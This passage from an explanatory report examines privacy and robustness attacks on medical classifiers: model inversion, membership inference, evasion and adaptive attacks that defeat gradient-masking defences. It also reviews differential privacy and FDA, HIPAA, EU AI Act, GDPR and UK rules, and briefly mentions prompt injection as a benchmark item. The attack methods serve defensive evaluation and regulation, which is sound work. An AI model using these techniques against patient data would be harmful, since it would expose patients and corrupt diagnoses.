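Torp and colleagues did not expect their formula to work for defences that only obstruct the attacker's search. Some of these defences seemed to provide privacy without a matching loss of robustness. Smith, Torp and Breuer asked in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* whether these defences really protected privacy or had only been tested against attacks that were too weak.

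The researchers tested 13 ways of training a face-recognition model, including ordinary training, nine defences and two strengths of adversarial training. They used each with two network designs and two sets of celebrity photographs, which gave 52 models. They then adapted the standard attack by changing its loss and making its initial steps ten times larger.

A defence called NegLS had looked very strong. It makes a model overconfident, which disrupts the gradient that the standard attack follows. On one set of photographs, the adapted attack raised leakage, the share of reconstructions that the separate classifier recognised, from 10.5% to 69.2%. The developers of NegLS had tried a different loss and larger steps, but not both together. With another defence, Trap-MID, leakage rose from 40.1% to 87.3%, more than the standard attack got from a model with no defence. These defences resemble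 the robustness defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, which also hid the gradient without removing the weakness.

The choice of classifier for evaluating the reconstructions also made a big difference. Smith and colleagues evaluated the same images with a second classifier, itself adversarially trained.

| Model that the attacker reconstructed faces from | Recognised by the ordinary classifier | Recognised by the adversarially trained classifier |
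|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Strongly adversarially trained | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy in the first column but to put it at serious risk in the second. The second classifier may favour images from a model trained the same way, and the researchers treat neither classifier as the correct measure. A third measure, which uses a face-recognition network to calculate the distance between a reconstruction and the nearest real photograph, doesn't resolve the disagreement. After the adapted attacks, the closest match was at a distance of 0.71 for the undefended model and 0.83 for the strongly adversarially trained one, which suggests that the undefended model leaked more.

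The researchers then tested how well robustness predicted leakage for 32 models that were not used to fit the formula. The error below is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual share of reconstructions that were recognised.

| Formula | How they measured leakage | Fit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard attack, ordinary classifier | 0.317 | 34.3 |
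| Refitted | Standard attack, ordinary classifier | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Refitted | Adapted attacks, ordinary classifier | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Refitted | Standard attack, adversarially trained classifier | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Refitted | Adapted attacks, adversarially trained classifier | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Much of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740 came from refitting the formula on a slightly different set of models, so the rise overstates the effect of better measurement. Even so, the adapted attacks and the second classifier cut the typical error from 28 points to 16. The relationship between robustness and reconstruction therefore seems to hold well beyond the original three defences.

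This result may not extend to medicine. All the models in this analysis recognised faces, and the attacker had white-box access and an image generator trained on other people's faces. Each category was one person, whereas our X-ray classifier's categories are diagnoses. The evidence across many defences is correlational, and the randomised experiment tested a training method that nobody would choose for a hospital.

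### How differential privacy works

The defences against inversion described so far come with no proof that they work. Differential privacy does offer a proof, by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the standard definition:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

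D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, M is a randomized training method, and O is any set of possible results. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. This ε is unrelated to the one that limits changes to pixels. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, and Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that it be no more than one divided by the number of records.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let O be the set of all models that would lead an attacker to call a patient a member. The left side is the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. If epsilon is 1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.27% of members, plus δ. If epsilon is 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the limit at that false-positive rate is above 100% and has no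 effect. A model with an epsilon of 8 may still resist today's attacks, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy changes how each training record affects the parameters:

1. Pick a small random batch of training records.
2. Work out the gradient for each record separately. This is the change to the parameters that would best reduce the model's loss on that record.
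3. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Combine the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Use the noisy result to update the parameters.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

In symbols, clipping replaces a record's gradient g with

$$\tilde{g} = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

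If the clipping limit is 1, an X-ray whose gradient has length 0.5 keeps its full influence, while one whose gradient has length 10 loses nine-tenths of its influence. Records that the model predicts poorly tend to have long gradients. Clipping therefore limits the influence of unusual patients whose records the model would otherwise memorise, but it also makes the model slower to learn from them.

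### What differential privacy costs

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical deep learning, published up to March 2025. The table shows results from four tasks, with epsilon in brackets.

| Task | No differential privacy | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT (AUC) | 0.997 | 0.993 (8.0) | 0.920 (0.5) |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.897 | 0.874 (7.9) | 0.840 (0.5) |
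| Speech disorders (accuracy) | 99.1% | 95.3% (7.5) | 88.3% (0.9) |
| Skin images (accuracy) | 69.1% | 61.2% (10) | 43.0% (3) |

The loss was small for CT scans and chest X-rays at an epsilon of about 8, but much larger for skin images. The review attributes such differences to smaller datasets, more varied inputs and harder tasks. In one set of experiments, private models failed to learn anything useful when trained from scratch, but stayed accurate if they had first trained on other images. In another, varying epsilon between about 1 and 10 hardly changed how well X-ray models worked on data from other hospitals.

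Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, citing recent work in which strong privacy protection reduced accuracy only slightly. The review suggests that this is realistic for some kinds of imaging with good pretraining, but not yet for medical data in general. Few of the reviewed studies tried several values of ε, and many left out δ or other details that a reviewer would need to check the privacy guarantee.

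An average loss can also hide larger losses for some patients. Only five of the studies examined whether differential privacy affected groups differently, mostly by age and sex. The effects varied between tasks, and in the speech models the added noise harmed some age groups more than others. Differential privacy may worsen diagnoses for small groups, whose data is often the most exposed without it.

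The effect on robustness has received even less attention. Mohammadi and colleagues list 19 tests of differentially private medical models against attacks, all of them privacy attacks. In theory, differential privacy doesn't provide robustness, because it limits how much the model depends on any one training record, not how much its answers change when the input changes slightly. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues warn in a 2021 paper, cited by Torp and colleagues, that gradient masking can lead testers to underestimate how much differential privacy threatens robustness. Evasion tests of private models therefore need the same adaptive attacks as tests of any other defence.

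### When one patient has many records

Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy on electrocardiograms and mammograms, training 200 models at each level of protection. Stronger protection lowered the risk of membership inference for all patients. However, at an epsilon of 1, the attack's AUC for some patients was higher than the mathematical guarantee seemed to allow.

The guarantee still held, but it applied to individual records, and some patients had several. Differential privacy compares datasets that differ by one record. Removing a patient with two records takes two such steps, so the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ applies twice. With an epsilon of 1 for each record, the limit on the patient's influence rises from about 2.7 to 7.4. The mammogram dataset had 360,159 images from 19,429 patients, an average of about 18.5 each. For 18 records at the same epsilon, the factor is about 66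 million, so a strong guarantee for each image can give the patient almost no protection.

The usual remedy is to treat all of a patient's records as one unit, by clipping their combined gradient and measuring privacy loss per patient. The training method then has to hide a larger contribution. Knolle and colleagues conclude that stopping membership inference for everyone requires patient-level protection. Their experiments are less informative about how much accuracy is lost, since they tuned the training for an epsilon of 100 and reused those settings for stronger privacy. Better tuning would probably have made the private models more accurate.

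A differential privacy guarantee can also be calculated for the wrong secret. *Beyond Membership* (2026) points out that most differential privacy software compares datasets with and without a record, which protects membership (whether the record was in the data). Often the secret is a detail within the record, such as its label, and the usual calculation overstates how well that detail is protected. Changing a diagnosis from "negative" to "HIV" amounts to removing one record and adding another, so an epsilon of 1 for membership may mean an epsilon of 2 for the diagnosis. A hospital that quotes an epsilon therefore has to say whether it applies to a record, a patient or a diagnosis.

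### Rounding scores and limiting queries

Restricting the model's answers takes much less work, because the hospital doesn't have to retrain the model. But modest rounding barely affects membership inference. In the earlier invented example, a confidence score of 94% was about 10 times as likely if the unusual patient's X-ray was in the training data. Rounding scores to whole percentages leaves that ratio at about 10, while rounding to the nearest 10% turns 94% into 90% and cuts the ratio to about 2.4.

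Even such coarse rounding doesn't protect everyone. The page would show every score above 95% as 100%, and for this patient, "100%" would be about 70 times as likely if their X-ray was in the training data as if it wasn't. The doctor also could no longer tell 96% from 99.9%. Hiding the scores removes more information but doesn't stop attacks that need only the diagnosis.

Query limits hinder model copying more than membership inference, which may need only one query about the target. The membership inference attack RMIA also needs other people's scores for comparison, but an attacker can collect them without looking suspicious. When Knolle and colleagues attacked two public X-ray classifiers, they checked many patients and compared each patient's score with the others'. An attacker with a list of targets could do the same through an ordinary account.

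Neither measure changes the model's parameters, so neither can make the model itself leakier or less robust. But if a reviewer tests only through a page that rounds the model's scores, the results won't cover attacks by anyone who obtains a copy of the model.

### Training a second model on the first one's answers

A hospital can also avoid releasing the model trained on its patients' records. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024) trained "teacher" models on reports and notes from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston to identify outcomes such as whether a patient's cancer was getting worse. They then used the teachers to label de-identified documents from MIMIC-IV, and trained "student" models to predict those labels without using any Dana-Farber patient's notes.

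The student models for oncologists' notes and for imaging reports had AUCs above 0.90 for every outcome, both at Dana-Farber and at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York.

The evidence that student models protect privacy is much weaker. Kehl and colleagues deliberately overfitted a new teacher to 100 notes and ran a membership inference attack on it, which had an AUC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82). When they tried to train a student on this teacher's answers, the attack's AUC fell to 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66). But the student had failed to learn and gave the same answer to every note, so its answers could reveal nothing and had no medical use. No one ran the attack on the students that worked. The test was also small, with only 80 notes to classify, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

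Those students probably leak less about Dana-Farber's patients, since any information has to pass through the teacher's labels, but it isn't clear how much less. They could also reveal which MIMIC-IV records they were trained on, so part of the risk moves to a different group of patients, although approved researchers can already access those records.

Releasing a student could also make evasion easier. Kehl and colleagues gave each student the same architecture as its teacher and trained it to reproduce the teacher's answers. If the hospital kept using the teacher, an attacker could build adversarial examples on the public student and try them on the teacher. The researchers did not test this.

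Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), a more elaborate version of the method, adds a mathematical guarantee. Developers divide the private records among many teachers, so that each record affects only one of them. The teachers vote on the label for each public document, and random noise hides the effect of any single vote. Suppose 180 of 250 teachers say that a cancer is getting worse and 70 say that it isn't. A patient whose records all went to the same teacher could change the 180 only to 179 or 181, a difference small enough for the noise to hide. Developers train the student only on the winning labels and track epsilon across all the votes. However, a hospital may not have enough records of a rare disease to train many good teachers.

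### Can one score stand in for the other?

Robustness tests don't predict leakage closely enough to replace privacy tests. For face reconstruction, the best version of the formula was typically wrong by about 16 percentage points, and some models with similar robustness leaked very different amounts. In tests by Smith and colleagues, two defended models had nearly identical accuracy under attack.

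| | TL-DMI | Trap-MID |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, bounds of 0.0025 and 0.0005 | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy under attack, bound of 0.00001 | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Reconstructions recognised after the adapted attacks | 45.9% | 87.3% |

One model leaked almost twice as much as the other, but a reviewer who took low robustness as a sign of privacy would have passed both. The adversarially trained classifier also recognised about twice as many of Trap-MID's reconstructions.

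Resistance to reconstruction doesn't rule out membership inference either. Torp and colleagues trained a face-recognition model on images whose name labels they had shuffled at random. Its categories no longer matched real people, so the attack couldn't reconstruct anyone's face. But the model had memorised the shuffled names for 99.6% of its training images and was right about only 0.1% of new ones. An attacker who knew the name attached to an image could almost always tell whether the image was in the training data.

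The link between robustness and leakage is useful as a warning that changing a model to improve one can make earlier tests of the other out of date. If a hospital adopts adversarial training after its classifier has passed a privacy test, the result applies only to the old model. The same is true of a robustness score measured before the hospital retrained the classifier with differential privacy.

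## What do the rules for medical and other sensitive models require?

A manufacturer that retrains its classifier has good technical reasons to repeat the tests for privacy leakage and accuracy under attack, but the law determines whether anyone can require it to. Medical-device rules mainly protect the patients a device diagnoses or treats. Data protection law also covers the people whose records trained the model. A company that sells our X-ray classifier to hospitals would usually have to comply with both.

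### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies can sell in the United States. It has authorised about 1,450 that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

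The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what manufacturers should submit. Its cybersecurity section gives seven examples of risk, including attacks on both accuracy and privacy: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift.

Some of the draft's definitions don't fit the attacks well. It describes inversion and stealing as the use of "forged or altered data" to infer details from a model or to copy it. It doesn't name membership inference, which an attacker can carry out with a genuine X-ray. It also describes overfitting as a deliberate attack, although it usually happens by accident. A manufacturer that relied on these definitions might look for tampering and miss a leak caused by its own training.

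The FDA asks manufacturers for a threat model, a risk assessment and an explanation of why their security tests suit the model's risks. The tests should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, the tester sends malformed inputs, such as corrupted image files, to see whether the software crashes or misbehaves. Fuzz testing is unlikely to find adversarial examples, because they are valid image files, and it doesn't compare the model's answers on patients in the training data with its answers on new patients. In penetration testing, people try to break into the system. They could also run PGD and membership inference, but only if the manufacturer includes those attacks in the test.

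The draft suggests access controls, encryption and de-identification to prevent data leakage. These do more to protect stored records than to stop the model's answers from leaking data, as Sarkar and colleagues showed with de-identified notes. The draft also recommends differential privacy, which limits leakage through answers, but lists it as a defence against forged data that causes overfitting or bias.

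The draft recommends adversarial training and strict input checks to counter evasion. Manufacturers should also explain how they handle the trade-offs between robustness and accuracy and between privacy and accuracy. The draft does not mention that adversarial training can increase leakage, so a manufacturer could follow the advice on evasion and make its privacy problem worse without having to report this under either trade-off.

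The FDA is much more exact about ordinary accuracy. For a clinical performance study, it asks manufacturers to set the criteria for success in advance, justify the number of patients and break down the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and type of equipment. It sets out no similar plan for measuring accuracy under attack or leakage, and it doesn't list attack results among the facts it wants in each device's public summary. It does list the size and source of the training data, which helps doctors judge whether a device suits their patients but also shows an attacker whose records to look for.

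The draft doesn't bind manufacturers, and a final version wouldn't either, because FDA guidance is only a recommendation except where it cites a specific legal requirement. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the publishing plan of the FDA's device centre, puts the final version on its B-list, for documents the FDA intends to publish "as resources permit". That fiscal year ended in September 2026, and no final version appears to have come out.

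Even so, manufacturers can't safely ignore it. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including on data poisoning and access to personal data. Some of the questions were about devices that don't connect to the internet. The law firm advises manufacturers, so it is well placed to notice such a change, but it gives no figures.

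The firm traces the increase to the draft and to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised technical report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. The report describes 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning. It names membership inference, which the FDA's draft does not, as well as model inversion and evasion. A manufacturer that uses the report to build a threat model would therefore have to consider both of our tests, although Hogan Lovells describes the report's risk assessment as tied to patient safety.

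### Binding duties for "cyber devices"

Congress added the binding US rules to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022 as section 524B, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. The section applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. An X-ray classifier that doctors use through an upload page would almost certainly qualify.

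The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale;
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure;
- provide updates and patches;
- list the software components in the device.

These duties could cover a model that leaks private data or is easy to fool, since an attacker could exploit either weakness. But none of the duties is specific to machine learning, and the law doesn't set out how the manufacturer should look for these weaknesses.

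The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the final guidance on meeting these duties. It replaced a version from June 2025 but, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with new quality management rules. The guidance sets five security objectives for AI and other devices: authenticity (including integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. Evasion threatens integrity, and privacy leakage threatens confidentiality.

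The amount of evidence should depend on the cybersecurity risk. In the FDA's example, a simple thermometer that isn't connected to anything may need few security controls, but one that feeds a safety-critical control system needs many more. Manufacturers should consider, among other things, how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness and whether doing so could harm a patient.

This approach suits evasion better than leakage. An altered X-ray that hides a case of pneumonia clearly harms the patient. But an insurer could use the classifier to find out that someone once had tuberculosis while the device still gives every current patient the right diagnosis. A manufacturer could then rate the risk of patient harm as low and do little testing for leakage. The FDA could object on grounds of confidentiality, but the guidance's general principles provide no method for weighing a former patient's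 loss of privacy against a current patient's missed diagnosis.

US law also lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes and how it will assess them in a predetermined change control plan, and then doesn't need a new submission for each one. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a plan allows retraining, a new model could reach hospitals without another FDA review, so the plan is the obvious place for a manufacturer to commit to repeating the tests for privacy leakage and accuracy under attack.

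### Generative devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that generate text or other content. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect. Comments closed on 19 October. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

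The FDA's discussion paper proposes examining a device somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. Testers would run it through standard benchmarks, then confirm its performance under more realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the benchmarks would cover. One is whether the device stays within its intended role when people try to manipulate it, including through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Another is robustness, which here means giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question or reorders the inputs, with no attacker involved.

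None of the ten elements in this summary covers leakage of training data. That is a serious gap for generative devices, because a model trained on clinical notes can reproduce their contents, as Ronaghi and colleagues showed. The paper does consider one result of memorisation, warning that public benchmarks may already be in a model's training data and so make the model look better than it is.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, has argued for this since 2024. It says studies before launch test one frozen version of a model on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. This argument is reasonable for diagnostic errors.

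Monitoring is much weaker for leakage. According to the law firm WSGR, the paper describes three kinds of monitoring, which are repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real answers, and checking for a decline in performance. None of these would distinguish an insurer's membership query from any other query. Monitoring would also come too late for patients whose details had already leaked.

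Few medical devices that use generative AI are on the market so far. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any. Innolitics names one product with a language model, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may differ on what counts as a generative device, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

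### HIPAA and models trained on patient records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its regulations apply to US healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. They protect health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to do so. The regulations were written for records and have no rule for deciding when a trained model contains such information.

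The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. In explaining the proposal, it wrote that the rules protect electronic patient information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data held by the organisations they cover. The department therefore accepts that a model can hold protected information, but it gave no test to identify which models do.

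The requirements depend largely on whether the developer de-identified the records before training. HIPAA allows two methods. Under "Safe Harbor", the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and most dates, and must not know of any way the remaining information could identify someone. Under "Expert Determination", a qualified expert must find only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. The department's guidance sets no number for "very small".

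Safe Harbor covers the records used to train a model, not the model's outputs. A hospital could remove all 18 identifiers, train a classifier and share it without testing for membership inference, which might still succeed. Expert Determination could address this risk better, because the expert could attack the finished model and consider who is likely to receive it. The rules don't require this assessment for a model trained on properly de-identified records.

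HIPAA covers robustness even less. The Security Rule requires organisations to analyse risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information. An intruder who alters an X-ray in a hospital's archive compromises the integrity of the record, whether or not the classifier then misreads it. But if a claimant sends an insurer an altered image and the classifier misreads it, the insurer may have stored exactly what it received, so the integrity of its record may be intact. HIPAA does not specify how often a model should resist such attacks.

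Many health apps fall outside HIPAA because patients give them information directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against unfair or deceptive practices and breaches of children's privacy law. In 2022 the FTC required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to delete algorithms built with data collected from children without proper parental consent. The case was about how the company got the data, so the FTC didn't have to show that the algorithms leaked it.

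### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of attack. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoning, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". The Act's introduction also lists membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model.

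The Act uses "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to errors, faults and unexpected conditions, and it covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A manufacturer that reports only how well its classifier performs on blurred images or images from a new brand of scanner might therefore cover robustness in the Act's sense without measuring accuracy under attack.

Most AI software that helps to diagnose disease counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because EU medical-device law requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to check it before sale. The Act was designed so that the notified body would check its requirements along with those of device law, and the manufacturer could keep one set of technical documents. Device law already requires manufacturers to manage information security risks, but it was written before these attacks were a common concern and doesn't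 name them.

As adopted, the Act would apply Article 15 to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and to most other high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for the other uses. In December 2025 it proposed a bigger change for medical devices: most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission could add similar requirements to device law instead. Manufacturers therefore need to check which dates and duties are in force.

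The Act requires providers to document their tests and to state in the instructions for use what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they tested for. But Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks to run or what score to reach. The Act leaves those details largely to technical standards, and directs the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. A company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards were late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay.

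### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR, the European data protection law, applies to personal data, meaning information about a person who can be identified, but not to anonymous information. A company that can show its model is anonymous can therefore use and share the model without meeting the GDPR's requirements for the model itself.

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. The opinion guides the authorities that enforce the GDPR but doesn't directly bind companies. If an authority departs from it, the EDPB can issue a binding decision.

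A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant "for any data subject". This applies both to extracting the data directly from the model and to obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. The authority must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The opinion requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a good average isn't enough. The requirement covers even the one patient in 1,000 who was highly exposed in the earlier invented example, where the attack's average AUC was close to that of random guessing. The EDPB also tells authorities to consider how unique the training records are.

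The condition about reasonable means makes this requirement less strict. Without it, the requirement might rule out almost any useful medical model, because Feldman's work suggests that accurate models often have to memorise unusual records. Authorities should consider the cost and time an attack would take, the technology available, and what other information the attacker could get. They may expect a public model to withstand more testing than one that only a hospital's employees can use. A high AUC alone doesn't show whether a model meets the requirement, because it doesn't account for the base rate or what the attacker already knows.

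A model that fails the test can still be used, but its owner has to treat it as personal data. That means having a lawful reason to use it and, for health data, meeting one of the GDPR's stricter conditions. If the hospital gives another company a copy, it may be sharing patient data. The EDPB also considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous, which gives authorities a good reason to ask for proof.

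The opinion describes that proof in more detail than any of the US texts. Authorities should look at how often and how well the owner has tested the model, including against:

- attribute and membership inference;
- the theft or repetition of training data;
- model inversion and reconstruction.

The owner's documents should ideally include the threat model, measures of how likely re-identification is, and the test results, including who ran the tests, when and how. They may also compare the number of parameters with the amount of training data. The EDPB warns that a model's resistance to well-known attacks shows only that it resists those attacks. It also expects authorities to consider direct access to the model, so rounding the scores shown on a page isn't enough to establish that the model protects personal data.

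If the owner can't show that its measures worked, the authority may conclude that the owner has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. But the opinion doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the methods it lists are suggestions. It also has little to do with evasion, and uses "robustness" to mean how well a model's anonymity holds up. The GDPR's general duty to keep data processing secure could cover altered inputs, but the opinion doesn't explain how to test for them.

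In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes isn't personal data for everyone in all circumstances. This can depend on whether the person holding the data can identify anyone. By analogy, a model might be personal data for the hospital that trained it but not for a company with no realistic way to link the model's answers to patients. In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR. The ruling and the proposal concern who could identify a patient, and neither suggests that an authority could ignore a few exposed patients because the rest are safe.

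### The United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, which is binding. The ICO's guidance on AI is advice on how to comply. In it, the ICO asks organisations to assess whether someone with access to a model could identify people in its training data by any means reasonably likely to be used, and to keep up with new attacks. The guidance describes membership inference and model inversion in some detail and also covers adversarial examples. As in the EU, the organisation has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

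Medical devices come under a different regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The main UK device regulations date from 2002 and don't mention attacks on machine learning. In 2021 the MHRA joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten principles for good machine learning practice, one of which calls for good software engineering and security. The principles aren't binding and don't name any particular attack.

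The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to test models in a security assessment before release, and to check that a model's outputs don't let users work out its training data or hidden features. The code is voluntary and lets developers choose the tests. A British hospital could make tests compulsory for its supplier by writing them into the contract.

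### A comparison with finance

Banks have been checking models for longer, and some of their rules on security testing are more exact. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its assumptions and check its results. That guidance was mainly about models that are wrong or misused, not models under attack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the more important financial firms to have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. The medical texts above set no binding duty with a fixed timetable for testing models against attacks. But the EU tests target a firm's critical systems, and the law doesn't require testers to measure whether a credit-scoring model reveals whose loan records it was trained on.

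### Named threats without a pass mark

The table compares what the main texts ask for with the standard that a model has to meet.

| Text | Does it bind? | Evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Threat model, fuzz and penetration tests, description of controls | None for leakage or accuracy under attack |
| Section 524B | Yes | Security plans and processes, list of software components | "Reasonable assurance" |
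| HIPAA, Expert Determination | Yes, for organisations that choose this method | Documented analysis of the data by an expert | "Very small" risk |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, once it applies | Documented tests, levels stated in the instructions | "Appropriate level" |
| EDPB opinion | Guides authorities that enforce binding law | Results of privacy attacks, documents on design and risk | "Insignificant" likelihood for any data subject |

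None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy under attack, a maximum AUC for membership inference or a required epsilon. The EDPB comes closest to a usable standard for leakage because it specifies whose risk counts, though not how much risk is acceptable. There is no equivalent for evasion. A manufacturer could report 90% accuracy under attack at a very small pixel bound or 62% at a larger one, and a regulator would have no basis in the texts for preferring either figure.

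Regulators have good reasons to avoid fixed numbers. A risk that is acceptable for a general X-ray classifier might be unacceptable for one trained on data from patients with HIV. Attacks also improve, so a fixed pass mark could soon be out of date. A legal limit on the average AUC could even do harm, because a model that completely exposes a few patients could meet it and gain official approval.

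Without an agreed method, the company that wants approval also chooses the attack, and a weak attack makes its model look more robust and more private. Regulators could standardize the method without setting a required score. They could require an adaptive attack, a stated threat model and results for the most exposed patients, then judge the scores in context. The FDA already takes a similar approach to clinical accuracy by asking manufacturers to plan the study and set the criteria for success before they see the results.

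## How does a reviewer test one model for both kinds of failure?

The medical rules don't set out a single procedure for testing both accuracy under attack and privacy leakage, so a reviewer has to combine methods from two fields. Writing the plan down before running any tests helps, because someone who has seen the results can keep only the attacks that make the model look good. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) also recommend that people independent of the release decision do the testing.

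For our X-ray classifier, the plan would have seven steps:

1. State who can reach the model, and how.
2. List what each of those people could gain.
3. Choose a strong attack for each threat, and decide what result would be acceptable.
4. Run the attacks on the model as doctors will use it.
5. Report the results with their uncertainty.
6. Release the model, restrict access to it or retrain it.
7. Repeat the tests after each change.

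### From attackers to attacks

The table applies the first three steps to the classifier.

| Who | Access | Possible gain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of staff | Uploads X-rays and reads scores | Learns that someone was in the training data | Membership inference through the upload page |
| Intruder in the image archive | Alters X-rays before the classifier reads them | A wrong diagnosis | Evasion, using an attack built on another model |
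| Competitor with an account | Sends thousands of queries | A free copy of the classifier | Model extraction with a fixed number of queries |
| Anyone, after a public release | Reads the parameters and tries attacks in private | Any of the above | White-box evasion, membership inference and attribute inference |

For the upload page, the reviewer gives the attack the same rounded scores a doctor sees. The number of queries is harder to set. Brännvall and colleagues suggest allowing more queries than one account permits, since an attacker can spread them over many accounts. They also warn that an attacker can save answers now and analyse them later with a better method.

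If the hospital plans to publish the model's parameters, the reviewer can add a safety margin by assuming an attacker who knows more than a real one probably would. That margin may not be enough if someone invents a better attack.

Membership tests compare training patients with new ones, so the reviewer should ask for the list of training patients at the start. Once the developers delete the training data, nobody can repeat the comparison.

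### Software for the tests

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, can run both kinds of test. It alters inputs with attacks such as PGD to measure how far accuracy falls, and it includes membership inference and model extraction attacks to test for leakage. Privacy Meter, another open-source tool, measures how much a model leaks about its training data, mainly through membership inference, but doesn't measure accuracy under attack.

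LeakPro is a Swedish open-source project for testing how much models leak. Its partners include the research organisations AI Sweden and RISE, the drug company AstraZeneca, Sahlgrenska University Hospital and the regional health authority in Halland. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, pays for it.

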